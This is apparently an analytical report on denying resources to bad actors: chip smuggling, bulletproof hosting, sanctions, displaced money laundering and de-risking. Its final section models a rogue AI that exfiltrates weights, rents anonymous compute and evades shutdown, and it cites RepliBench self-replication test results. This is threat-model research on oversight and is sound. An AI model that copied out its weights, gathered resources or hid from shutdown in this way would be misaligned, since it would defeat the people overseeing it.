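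Congress has not yet made these checks compulsory. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and lawmakers want to add it to the annual defence bill. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to start requiring safeguards on exported chips, with a choice of location signals, audits or other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let a dishonest owner prepare for them. Smugglers have already used dummy servers to disguise shipments to China.

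The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On the day of Huang's testimony, the Senate committee's chairman backed a group of chip bills for the defence package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Nvidia has said it will require certain foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

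### Are goods easier to deny than money?

Prices suggest that controlled goods are harder to smuggle than money is to launder. Professional launderers charged Colombian traffickers perhaps 10–15% to bring their money home, and Chinese networks charge cartels 1–2%. Russia pays around 75% more for controlled goods. In the two Chinese deals for which Epoch AI gives both prices, smuggled chips sold for 1.3 and 2.1 times what the manufacturer had charged.

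Any dollar can replace a lost one, but a particular chip may have no good substitute and only one maker. Goods are also bulkier. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg and costs roughly $300,000, while the same value in €500 notes weighs less than a kilogram. Still, bulk is not much of an obstacle to transport. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips in two years. In servers of eight, these would weigh

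466,000 ÷ 8 × 130 kg = 7,600 tonnes,

or about 76 loads for a large cargo plane, which is less than one flight a week. The greater risk for smugglers is that inspectors can visit a data centre and count what is there, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed's sites.

Buyers of complex goods also need help after the sale. Chips break down and need spare parts and software updates, which a smuggler can't easily provide. Nvidia called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition". But workshops in Shenzhen now repair banned chips, and the manufacturer's service staff don't always notice smuggling. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent people to check the installation, yet Epoch AI lists its chips as diverted by smugglers.

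Export controls on AI chips have mainly limited how much computing power China can get. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China, the world's second-largest economy, has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips it uses remotely, or 14% of the worldwide total of about 20 million. The controls don't explain all of the gap, since China discouraged purchases of the H20 after the United States allowed them again.

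Scale also explains much of the difference between the cases. Iran needed about a thousand sensors, and one trader with a few contacts could supply them. A company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips working together, which is much harder to arrange in secret. But it can avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country, which American rules generally allow.

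## Can criminals rent computers beyond the reach of the law?

Someone who can't buy a computer can often rent one, and most online criminals rent. Fake bank websites and the software that controls networks of hacked machines have to run on somebody's server. Ordinary hosting companies, which rent out servers, normally close an account once victims or the police show that a customer is using it for crime. But "bulletproof" hosting companies knowingly ignore abuse complaints and police requests.

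### How the business works

Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks, which produced so much abuse that security companies could easily recognise and block them. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) describe in *Platforms in Everything* how the hosts then turned to resale. They rent servers from ordinary companies and sublet them to criminals, whose traffic then comes from the same network as that of many honest customers. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in five other countries warn in *Bulletproof Defense* (2025) that hosts increasingly resell leased or stolen infrastructure, and that the companies it comes from may not know.

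A host can also change its name without moving a machine. Every server on the internet has a numerical address, and regional registries record which company holds each block of addresses. Each network that carries these blocks has its own identifying number, and a host can get a new one within two to five business days. If the host sets up a new company and transfers the addresses to it, the same servers keep running under another name, and filters based on the old number stop working.

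Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, used at least five other names. It advertised on crime forums for customers engaged in "all illegal/black hat activities", according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. One customer was a forum that sold sexual images of children, and authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained about it without success. The FBI seized Virtualine's web address in October 2026. Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* that by then the host had taken in almost a fifth of the illicit inflow that researchers had tracked that year. Seizing a host's web address doesn't shut down its customers' servers.

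### Inside MaxiDed

Researchers usually have to study such firms from the outside. MaxiDed is an exception, because Dutch and Thai police seized its servers in May 2018 and arrested two men. Noroozian and colleagues, whose team included members of the Dutch police, analysed its orders, prices and payments from January 2011 until the seizure. The records matched more than two years of police wiretap data, so the owners probably hadn't falsified them.

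MaxiDed, legally based in Dominica, was a marketplace that held no internet addresses. Fourteen outside merchants found servers offered by ordinary hosting companies, added a mark-up and listed them on MaxiDed's website, ticking boxes for the kinds of abuse they would allow. Once a customer had paid, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. Customers didn't know that a merchant was involved. Most merchants seem to have had no reseller agreement with the hosting companies, so the companies had little reason to suspect that someone else would use the servers.

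Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company closed the server early. They limited this risk by renting for short periods. The median lease was 31 days for servers where MaxiDed allowed the riskiest kind of abuse and 91 days for servers where it allowed none. Even so, hosting companies closed no more than 23% of the servers in any risk group before the lease ran out. MaxiDed mostly sold cheap, replaceable servers, and customers had to arrange much of their own protection against closure.

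Hosts charged surprisingly little extra for permitting abuse. The median physical server cost $146 a month with that permission and $95 without it, a difference of 54%. For virtual servers, which are shares of a physical machine, the difference was 40%. Both premiums are smaller than the one Russia pays for controlled goods.

In just over seven years MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million. After it had paid the merchants, and the hosting companies whose servers it sold directly, it had

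$3.395 million − $1.589 million − $1.526 million = $0.280 million

left to cover staff, offices and equipment. Its owners did much better from a file-sharing service that spread child abuse images, among other things. That service made almost $4.4 million after costs and ran up about $400,000 in unpaid bills for servers from MaxiDed. The researchers suspect that the owners valued MaxiDed more as a source of cheap servers than for its profits.

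### Where was MaxiDed vulnerable?

A chokepoint among MaxiDed's suppliers would have been hard to find. Its servers came from 394 hosting companies, of which 15 supplied half of the abuse-allowing servers it sold and 57 supplied 80%. Sellers who advertised through spam, by contrast, relied mostly on three banks. Customers bought only a fifth of MaxiDed's abuse-allowing offers, so losing a few suppliers would hardly have caused a shortage.

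The merchants were a better target, since two of them made 89% of these offers. But outsiders had almost no way to identify them. The researchers checked 220 servers from reputable hosting companies. The public address records listed a separate user for only 24% of them, and none of the records mentioned MaxiDed.

Blocking the servers after the event didn't work well either. In 2017, no blacklist in the researchers' data flagged more than 40 of the 906 internet addresses they had linked to MaxiDed's customers.

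Payments were a weakness for MaxiDed for several years. Most of its early revenue came through WebMoney, an online payment company, and PayPal became so difficult to use that MaxiDed dropped it in early 2018. By then customers had paid about $1.3 million in bitcoin, and the site had recently added eight other cryptocurrencies.

Noroozian and colleagues conclude that the authorities could either close the platform itself, which is difficult to do repeatedly, or make it more expensive to run. On MaxiDed's own figures, a cost increase of

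$280,618 ÷ $3,114,825 = 9%

would have wiped out what it earned. This makes the firm look more fragile than it was. It could have raised its prices, at least for customers who had nowhere else to go, and it stayed open in 2017 and 2018 while losing money, presumably because the file-sharing service was so profitable. MaxiDed is also a single firm whose records end in 2018, so other hosts may have healthier margins.

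### What happened to hosts under sanctions

In 2025 Western governments imposed sanctions on several of the best-known hosts. The United States, Britain and Australia began in February with Zservers, which had served LockBit, a ransomware group that locked victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Intel 471's *Zservers bulletproof hosting for crime* reports that a forum account, which the sanctions attribute to one of the operators, then announced that Zservers would take no new orders but that current customers could still ask for service. Dutch police took 127 of the firm's servers offline in the same week, so it is hard to tell how much effect the sanctions had on their own.

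Stark Industries had more warning. Its founders registered the company in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it became a base for pro-Russian cyberattacks. The EU sanctioned the firm, its owner and its chief executive on 20 May 2025. The press had reported the plan on 8 May from a leaked document, but Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) reports that Stark's Russian addresses began moving to another company on 10 April. Nine days after the sanctions, Stark's parent company announced a new brand, run by the Dutch company WorkTitans, and said it had handed over all its assets. Recorded Future, which sells information on cyber threats, judged the sanctions largely ineffective.

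KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) points out that the EU had also overlooked a second Dutch company, through which Stark connected to the rest of the internet. A year later, on 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested the men behind the two companies on suspicion of supplying sanctioned parties and seized more than 800 servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Customers received a message that their data was permanently lost. One of the two men denies evading sanctions and says that WorkTitans took over the equipment before the sanctions came into force. The sanctions gave Dutch investigators a legal basis for the arrests, but stopping the servers required a raid in the country where they were located.

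The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, on 1 July 2025. On 20 July the security firm Silent Push detected blocks of Aeza's internet addresses moving to a company called Hypercore. That November, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front company for Aeza, The Record reported. Meanwhile, a German network continued to connect Aeza's British company to the internet, according to Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*. The network's representative replied to critics that Aeza's main company was not a contractual customer and that the network complied with German law. A part-owner had also kept Aeza running after Russia detained two of its leaders over an online drug market, according to an earlier report by The Record.

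According to the Australian Federal Police (2025), Media Land, another Russian host, had served criminals for ten years when the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it on 19 November 2025. Some of its equipment was within the law's reach, since it also operated in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, according to court documents described by Mahoning Matters. Britain's National Crime Agency expected the sanctions to "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan and carry out their schemes (*Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, 2025).

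Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) provides the best evidence on what followed. Media Land's most heavily protected service was still fully running in April 2026, five months after the sanctions. Late that month, a customer complained that it had been down for days, probably because a Moscow court had put the operator under house arrest in a payment fraud case.

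Intel 471 had been tracking 2,240 web domains that belonged to the service's customers, and checked them again in June:

| Customer domains in June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still active on the host's known servers | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

The third group probably overstates the damage, because criminals often abandon websites after a short time anyway. Of the domains that moved, 84 went to Cloudflare, a large American company where their owners run a greater risk of detection. The servers that stayed online may have had a new manager or may have kept running without one.

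American prosecutors had secretly indicted the operator, two associates and two companies in December 2024 over crimes that cost victims more than $62 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. They made the charges public in July 2026. The same month, the United States sanctioned First VPN, a service that helped ransomware groups hide their location. European police had already taken down its equipment in May (SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026)), so the sanctions mainly made it harder for the service to return.

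American sanctions can be devastating for someone who relies on ordinary services. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, credit card and e-mail after the United States sanctioned her in 2025 (Whittaker, 2026). Sanctions do much less harm to a host that takes cryptocurrency and rents its servers through other people.

### What governments ask of network operators

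On the day of the Media Land sanctions, CISA and its partners published their guidance for the companies that carry a host's traffic. They advise these companies not to block a whole network if only part of it is criminal. They recommend keeping a list of addresses the company is confident are malicious, filtering as narrowly as possible, and reviewing the list often, because an address may later pass to an honest user. They also recommend giving anyone blocked by mistake a quick way to complain.

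Internet providers should also check their customers before leasing them anything. The guidance suggests asking for proof of identity, company details and a bank account, which the customer can confirm with a one-cent payment. Bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and e-mail addresses that can receive messages but not send them, so a provider should ask the customer to send it a code, not just read back one they received.

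The most ambitious proposal is a code of conduct for the whole industry. Providers would block a network's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, then ask that network or its supplier to confirm that the abusive customers had gone. If they hadn't, providers would block the addresses again. Providers would write these rules into the contracts under which they exchange traffic. A supplier that protected a bulletproof host would then risk losing its connections to everyone else, much as a bank that serves a sanctioned customer risks losing its access to dollars.

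All of this is voluntary, however. A provider that turns customers away loses their fees and has to pay for the checks, while a competitor that ignores the code can take the business. The agencies hope only to make bulletproof hosting less useful, and perhaps to push criminals towards companies that respond to the police.

### Sellers who don't ask

Many legitimate companies also rent out servers without checking the customer's identity. Unlike banks, cloud companies have traditionally not been required to identify their customers, although the US government proposed such a requirement in 2024. Some small hosts ask only for an e-mail address and accept cryptocurrency, which appeals to dissidents and journalists as well as criminals. On peer-to-peer markets, people and small firms rent out their own machines, including the graphics chips that run AI models, through a website that handles the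 payments.

These sellers differ from a bulletproof host in how they respond when they learn about a crime. The table shows typical practice, but individual firms vary.

| Source of the computer | What the seller knows about the user | What usually follows a serious complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof host | Often that the business is criminal | Nothing, a fee or a new address |
| Small host without identity checks | An e-mail address and a payment | It closes the server |
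| Peer-to-peer market | An e-mail address and a payment | The market closes the account |
| Large cloud company | Card, phone number and billing history | It suspends the account |
| Stolen or resold account | Somebody else's details | The seller closes it or returns it to its owner |

For a short crime, the difference may not matter much. MaxiDed's customers got most of what they needed from ordinary companies that didn't know who was using their servers. A seller that closes accounts after a complaint is a much greater obstacle to an operation that has to run for months, but only if somebody notices and complains. That may never happen if the user causes no visible harm.

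Criminals can also get computing from large clouds. In 2021 a man in Nebraska opened accounts with two big American cloud companies in the names of businesses he controlled, and persuaded them to give him more computing power and let him pay later. According to American prosecutors, he used $3.5 million worth of computing, never paid for it, and earned about $1 million in cryptocurrency by mining (getting paid for calculations that maintain a blockchain). Other criminals steal existing accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and then sold access. Stolen accounts can provide powerful computing, but the access tends to end when the real customer sees the bill.

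### Could this market run a large AI model?

MaxiDed managed 1,620 servers at its peak. They were suited to websites, spam and file-sharing, and one that it advertised in Saudi Arabia had a general-purpose Intel processor. Large cloud companies, by contrast, have single data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Nobody seems to have counted how many such chips can be rented without an identity check, but it is easier to work out what a particular model would need.

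DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least

671 ÷ 80 = 8.4, or nine chips.

That means two servers with eight chips each. A user can fit the model on one such server by storing its numbers less precisely, at half a byte each, but this loses some quality. Small cloud companies rent out servers like this by the hour, and some of them take cryptocurrency. A customer who doesn't want to give a name can therefore rent enough computing power to run one copy of a large model.

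A bulletproof host without AI chips could run the model too, but slowly. Suppose it has a server with a terabyte of ordinary memory, which the processor can read at 200 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, so it could write at most

200 ÷ 37 = 5.4 tokens per second.

That is about as fast as a person reads, and enough for one patient user. An H100 has about 17 times the memory bandwidth.

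Peer-to-peer markets have less usable capacity for this purpose than their size suggests. Many of the machines on them have gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory or less, and DeepSeek-R1 would need 28 of the 24-gigabyte cards. The H100s inside one server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, while a fast home internet connection carries about 0.125 gigabytes a second, or 7,200 times less, so cards in different houses can't easily run one large model together. A single card can run a smaller model of about 30 billion parameters.

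The number of copies matters more than whether one will run. A thousand copies of DeepSeek-R1 on two servers each would need

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 chips.

That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts worldwide, but a very large order for a small cloud. Sellers usually want a contract and some evidence that the customer can pay before they commit so much hardware. Someone who wanted to stay anonymous would have to rent from many sellers at once and replace accounts as the sellers closed them, or pose as an ordinary business at a large cloud.

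## When one channel is closed, where does the illicit money go?

Criminals rarely give up when authorities close the channel they use. Bulletproof hosts reopened under new names, and most of the spam pharmacies that lost a bank account found another bank. Criminologists call this move to another channel, place or method "displacement".

### What a closure costs the offenders

Displacement is full if all of the activity moves, and partial if some of it stops. If offenders give up, there is no displacement. Sometimes crime also falls in nearby places that the authorities left alone, perhaps because offenders don't know how far the new controls reach. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

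Suppose a channel carries an amount F of criminal money each year. Authorities close it, a share d of the money moves to a new route, and that route costs an extra c on each dollar. The offenders then lose

(1 − d)F + dcF.

If F is $100 million, d is 0.9 and c is 5%, the loss is

0.1 × $100 million + 0.9 × 0.05 × $100 million = $14.5 million.

These numbers are only an illustration. The table keeps F and c the same and changes the share that moves.

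| Share of the money that moves | Loss to offenders |
|---|---|
| 100% (full displacement) | $5 million |
| 90% | $14.5 million |
| 50% | $52.5 million |
| 0% (no displacement) | $100 million |

The result depends mostly on d, which is the hardest number to observe. The formula probably overstates the loss, because it counts all the money that doesn't move as gone. A trafficker who can't launder $10 million in cash still has the cash and can spend some of it.

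The new route can also be cheaper than the old one. Mexico's limits on dollar deposits pushed cartels towards professional launderers, and many cartels now use Chinese networks that charge only 1–2%. If c were −5% in the example, the loss would fall to $5.5 million.

### Does street crime move around the corner?

Criminologists have studied displacement mostly in streets and neighbourhoods. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of the comparisons and benefits spreading beyond the target in 27%. Reviews of "hot spots" policing, in which police concentrate on a few high-crime blocks, find that displacement is usually partial at most and that crime in the surrounding blocks often falls.

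A study in Jersey City by David Weisburd and colleagues helps explain why. Police cracked down on one area known for drug dealing and another known for prostitution, and crime did not rise in the surrounding blocks. People who worked there told the researchers they were reluctant to move to unfamiliar streets, where rivals might threaten them and regular customers wouldn't find them. Some changed their methods instead, for example by making appointments.

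Money is less tied to a place than street crime. A launderer can send it to another country as easily as to another bank on the same street, and professional launderers make their living by finding new routes. It is also harder to track where the money went, because researchers can't check a few neighboring blocks for it, as they did for crime in Jersey City. On the other hand, launderers need partners they trust, much as dealers need customers who can find them. The benefits of enforcement can also spread in finance. When the United States threatened one bank in Macau, banks elsewhere in Asia and in Europe also dropped their North Korean customers.

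### From Caribbean companies to American car washes

*Unintended Consequences of Anti-Money-Laundering Regulations* (Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2026) is the most direct study of displaced laundering. From 2008, the FATF's Caribbean counterpart inspected havens such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which then tightened their controls. The economists asked whether American criminals who had used these havens began to launder money through businesses in the United States.

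Their 2024 working paper, *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, sets out the reasoning in a model. Suppose a criminal gets 75 cents of clean money for every dollar sent offshore. The criminal can also buy local front companies, but each one adds to the risk of detection, since too many car washes in one town attract attention. The criminal therefore buys fronts until the next one would return no more than 75 cents on the dollar. If stricter rules cut the offshore return to 65 cents, a few more fronts become worthwhile, so some money moves into them and the rest stays offshore at a higher cost.

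To test this, the economists used the Panama Papers and three other leaks of offshore records. They counted the links that each American county had formed with companies in seven havens by 2004, then compared how counties with many links and counties with few changed after 2009. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which had 94% of the links, began to enforce their new rules strictly that year. The comparison allows for differences in population, income and unemployment, and for anything that affected a whole state.

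Before the reforms, the number of businesses followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Afterwards, a county with one standard deviation more exposure lost 3% of its offshore links and gained 0.6% more businesses. The growth was concentrated in small, new firms and in trades that take a lot of cash. According to RFBerlin's summary of the study, *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, the new firms also had few workers and unusually high revenue per worker, and cash purchases of property became more common. The effect on the number of businesses was about twice as large in counties that the government classes as drug-trafficking areas as it was elsewhere.

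This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't identify any launderers. The exposed counties are mostly in big cities, and 2009 was also the bottom of a recession, from which cities may have recovered differently than other places. The statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. Drug-trafficking counties also tend to be more populous, so a different recovery could also explain the stronger effect there.

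The size of the effect is much less certain. The economists estimate that the reforms led to about 47,000 extra businesses worth $14 billion. Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025) compares this with 10% of the annual American market for illegal drugs. But the businesses appeared over about seven years, so their value comes to roughly $2 billion a year, or 1.4% of that market. Nor is the price of a business the amount of money that passes through it. The working paper's own estimate was only $7 billion. By its figures, the average county lost 1.56% of about 12 offshore links and gained eight businesses, which means

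8 ÷ (0.0156 × 12) = 43 businesses for every lost link.

The leaks cover only part of the offshore industry, so the true ratio must be lower, but it is still a reason for caution about the national total.

In CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026), Peri compares the displacement of illicit money to "squeezing a balloon." The study can't show that all the money moved elsewhere, as the comparison implies, because nobody knows how much criminal money was in the havens before the reforms.

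### Drug money in Colombian banks

Colombia provides evidence that a control can keep money out of banks without sending it to other banks. In 2008 the country's financial regulator ordered banks to build systems for detecting laundering. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams used earlier cocaine seizures to measure how much drug trade each municipality had, then compared bank deposit growth before and after the rule.

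In municipalities with one standard deviation more drug activity, annual deposit growth fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a previous average of 9.5%. The fall began about 18 months after the rule, when prosecutors started to receive many more laundering cases. Enforcement therefore seems to have mattered more than the rule itself.

To check whether the money had moved elsewhere, the researchers also looked at what Colombian residents held through banks in Switzerland, Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. These holdings fell by about 37% compared with those in less risky countries, so Slutzky and colleagues conclude that laundering declined and did not just relocate. That conclusion goes too far, because the test covers only foreign bank holdings, and traffickers could have kept their cash, smuggled it or bought property with it. Governments were also pressing these havens over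 tax secrecy at the time, which may explain part of the fall.

The policy hurt lawful businesses. Banks that had relied on deposits from cocaine areas had less money to lend, so they cut lending in places with little or no drug trade. Small firms that borrowed from these banks lost sales and invested less. For a firm with one standard deviation more exposure, the fall in sales was 9.3% larger. The published version, *Drug money and bank lending*, uses satellite images of night-time lights to check whether the lost business had moved to other firms or the informal economy, and finds that it had not.

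Colombia produced an estimated 1,379 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, 31% more than a year earlier. Many other things affect production, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the bank rule, but traffickers could evidently still finance a growing business.

### Why small American banks pulled back

A change in American enforcement had a different result. In late 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over laundering failures, and regulators became much stricter with other banks. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume compared drug-trafficking counties with other counties before and after 2012.

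In the drug-trafficking counties small banks cut back and large ones expanded, while the total number of branches hardly changed relative to other counties. Compliance is relatively expensive for a small bank because it needs much of the same staff and software as a large one. The paper cites an industry survey that put the cost at 0.83% of assets for small banks and 0.08% for large ones. For a bank with $200 million in assets, that is

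$200 million × 0.0083 = $1.66 million a year.

American banks often earn around 1% of their assets in annual profit, or about $2 million for a bank with $200 million in assets, so higher compliance costs can easily make a branch unprofitable.

Lawful borrowers fared better than in Colombia because large banks increased their lending enough to replace what the small banks had provided. Small businesses in these counties grew, and Ağca and colleagues found no sign that businesses suited to laundering drove this growth. They also found no change in local crime. Launderers whose bank closed could have moved to a large bank, which isn't necessarily harder to fool, as TD Bank's guilty plea showed. The study has no data on whether they did.

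The Caribbean study covers the years up to 2015, so better lending after 2012 may explain some of the later business growth that Colella and colleagues attribute to displaced laundering. It can't explain the start of that growth, which came in the first two years after the Caribbean reforms.

### How Garantex became Grinex

The case of Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange that served Russia, makes it easier to follow particular customers from one channel to the next, which studies of whole counties can't do. Garantex was founded in Estonia in 2019 and lost its licence there in 2022 because of poor controls, according to Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*. The United States sanctioned it the same year, but it went on serving sanctioned customers by hiding which wallets it owned. American officials say it directly helped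 ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals launder more than $100 million, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*.

On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the web domain of the exchange Garantex and froze more than $26 million of its cryptocurrency (law firm Willkie, 2025). American prosecutors published charges against two executives the next day, and Indian police reportedly arrested one of them soon afterwards. Meanwhile, Garantex officers created a new exchange called Grinex and moved customers and funds to it.

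Many customers had lost access to their money in the freeze, and Grinex gave them a strong reason to follow by letting them recover it in A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble. A sanctioned Russian defence bank, Promsvyazbank, and a payments company, A7, had announced the token in January, two months before the raid. They promoted it as a way to pay for foreign trade, according to Cyprus Mail's *Transfers with rouble-backed crypto coin pass $40 billion after July spike* (2025). RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine* describes such tokens as part of a deliberate effort to build a parallel financial system.

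By the end of July 2025, people had transferred more than $40 billion in A7A5. That total counts a token each time it moves and includes trade payments that had never gone through Garantex, so it doesn't measure how much of the old exchange's business survived. But the takedown clearly hadn't shut Russian users out of cryptocurrency.

Governments then targeted the whole network. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Grinex, A7 and the Kyrgyz issuer of the A7A5 token, and in October the EU banned all transactions in the token. Britain also sanctioned Grinex and the issuer, and in May 2026 it extended its sanctions to four more exchanges, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* from PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute.

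By January 2026 total transfers had passed $100 billion, but daily volume had dropped from a peak of over $1.5 billion to about $500 million, Bloomberg Law's *Russia-Linked Stablecoin’s Transactions Top $100 Billion in Year* (2026) reports. In July the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) cited Elliptic's finding that average daily volume was 96% below its peak of a year earlier. With a peak of $1.5 billion, that would leave

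$1.5 billion × 0.04 = $60 million a day.

The head of Promsvyazbank gave a more favorable account in August, saying that the token had handled nearly $140 billion since its launch (Aris, 2026, *Russia's ruble stablecoin has turned over $140bn since launch*). Both statements can be true, because a running total keeps growing even when daily volume falls. The total took about 207 days to rise from $100 billion to $140 billion, an average of some $190 million a day, which is consistent with daily volume falling from $500 million to $60 million.

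Sanctions only partly explain this decline. Russia's central bank, which opposes domestic cryptocurrency use, tightened control of card purchases of the token in late 2025. In April 2026 Grinex stopped accepting card payments, which removed the last easy way for ordinary users to buy A7A5. Later, the only exchange where the token traded in large amounts became unavailable.

Russia's trade in cryptocurrency may not have fallen as much as A7A5 did, because the token's users could have switched to dollar stablecoins and private brokers, which RUSI describes as indispensable for Russia's cross-border payments. But the second round of measures probably did more damage than the first, because it reached the token's issuer and sponsors as well as one exchange.

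### Who pays when banks drop a whole class of customers?

In October 2026 the crypto exchange KuCoin stopped serving users in Russia and Belarus. It was the third large exchange to announce such restrictions that month, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). Banning everyone in a country is simpler than finding the few customers who break sanctions, but it also cuts off people who have done nothing wrong.

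Banks that de-risk also close the accounts of money-transfer firms, charities and smaller foreign banks. Suppose a money-transfer firm brings a bank $20,000 a year, but checking its payments properly would cost $30,000 (invented figures). The bank would lose money even if the firm were honest, so it closes the account. *Debanked* (Whyte, 2024), a paper for a British free-market think tank, likewise discusses such closures in terms of risk-adjusted profits and the cost of information.

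In 2013 Barclays told most of the money-transfer firms it served in Britain that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, the largest carrier of remittances to Somalia, won a temporary court order to keep its account. Ağca and colleagues note that many American banks told government auditors they had scaled back near the Mexican border because of fines and stricter enforcement. Banks have also cut ties with other banks. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

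The bank avoids a possible fine, while its former customers bear most of the cost. A 2015 report from the Center for Global Development, *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries*, warns that people in poor countries are particularly exposed. If a migrant sends home $200 a month and the fee rises from 5% to 8%, the family loses

$200 × 0.03 × 12 = $72 a year.

De-risking can also help launderers. Migrants who lose their bank-linked transfer service may turn to hawala, where their legitimate transfers make criminal ones harder to detect.

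### What decides how much of the money moves?

Displacement is easiest where offenders have many substitutes. If offshore accounts are closed, drug cash can still go into a restaurant, a house or a courier's suitcase. A7A5 was more vulnerable because it depended on the only exchange willing to trade it in large amounts.

The time it takes to set up a new channel matters less for money than for goods. A missile factory that lacks a sensor has to stop, but a trafficker with savings can usually wait a few months for a new route. A group that pays fighters every month cannot wait as long. Preparation shortens the delay. Grinex could replace Garantex quickly because its managers, its customers and the token were already in place.

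Offenders can't sue if money they hand over disappears, so they prefer partners they know. Grinex inherited the trust of Garantex's customers and reinforced it by giving them back their money. A new exchange run by unknown people would have had more trouble attracting those customers. Arresting the managers or infiltrating the network may therefore do more lasting damage than seizing a web address.

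Large sums are harder to move than small ones. Peri points out that a criminal who bought every restaurant in Boulder, Colorado, would probably attract an audit, but one who bought a few restaurants, florists and car dealerships might not. Suppose each business can take in $200,000 of criminal cash a year without looking suspicious. A group laundering $1 million a year would need five businesses, while a group laundering $100 million would need 500, and hundreds of people willing to run them and keep quiet.

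## Would money be what limits a rogue AI?

Cutting off a rogue AI's money would stop it only if it would run short of money before anything else it needs. The approach looks promising because a rogue AI exists only while somebody's computer runs it, and computers cost money from the first hour, whereas a trafficker who loses a bank account can live on cash for months.

### What a rogue AI would need

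It would need its weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as DeepSeek-R1. An AI based on a company's secret model would first have to copy the weights out of the company's network. At 0.125 gigabytes a second, the speed of a fast home connection, copying a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes

671 ÷ 0.125 = 5,368 seconds,

or about an hour and a half. A developer can make this much slower by capping how much data leaves its network.

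The AI would also need chips to run on, and accounts with companies that rent out chips, provide email and handle payments. It might need people for tasks that software can't do, such as signing for a delivery. Finally, it would need time, because whoever discovers it may be able to switch it off.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar list to design RepliBench, a set of tests for AI agents (models that can use tools and act on their own). The tests cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running. AISI tested seven leading models, and on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks the best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people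 to give them money. They failed completely at a test that required passing customer identity checks. These results date from 2025, so they don't show what current models can't do, but they suggest that spending money was easier for an AI than proving an identity.

### When does more money stop helping?

A binding constraint is the scarce input that limits growth, so that more of any other input would not help. For a rogue AI, a simple version is

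running copies = the smallest of (money ÷ cost per copy), (reachable chips ÷ chips per copy) and (copies that usable accounts can host).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI has $1.75 million a year and each copy needs an eight-chip server that costs $175,000 a year. It can find 2,000 chips for rent, but it has only six accounts, each of which can rent one server. It has enough money for ten copies and enough chips for 250, but its accounts limit it to six.

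| Situation | Copies money allows | Copies chips allow | Copies accounts allow | Copies running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 250 | 6 | 6 |
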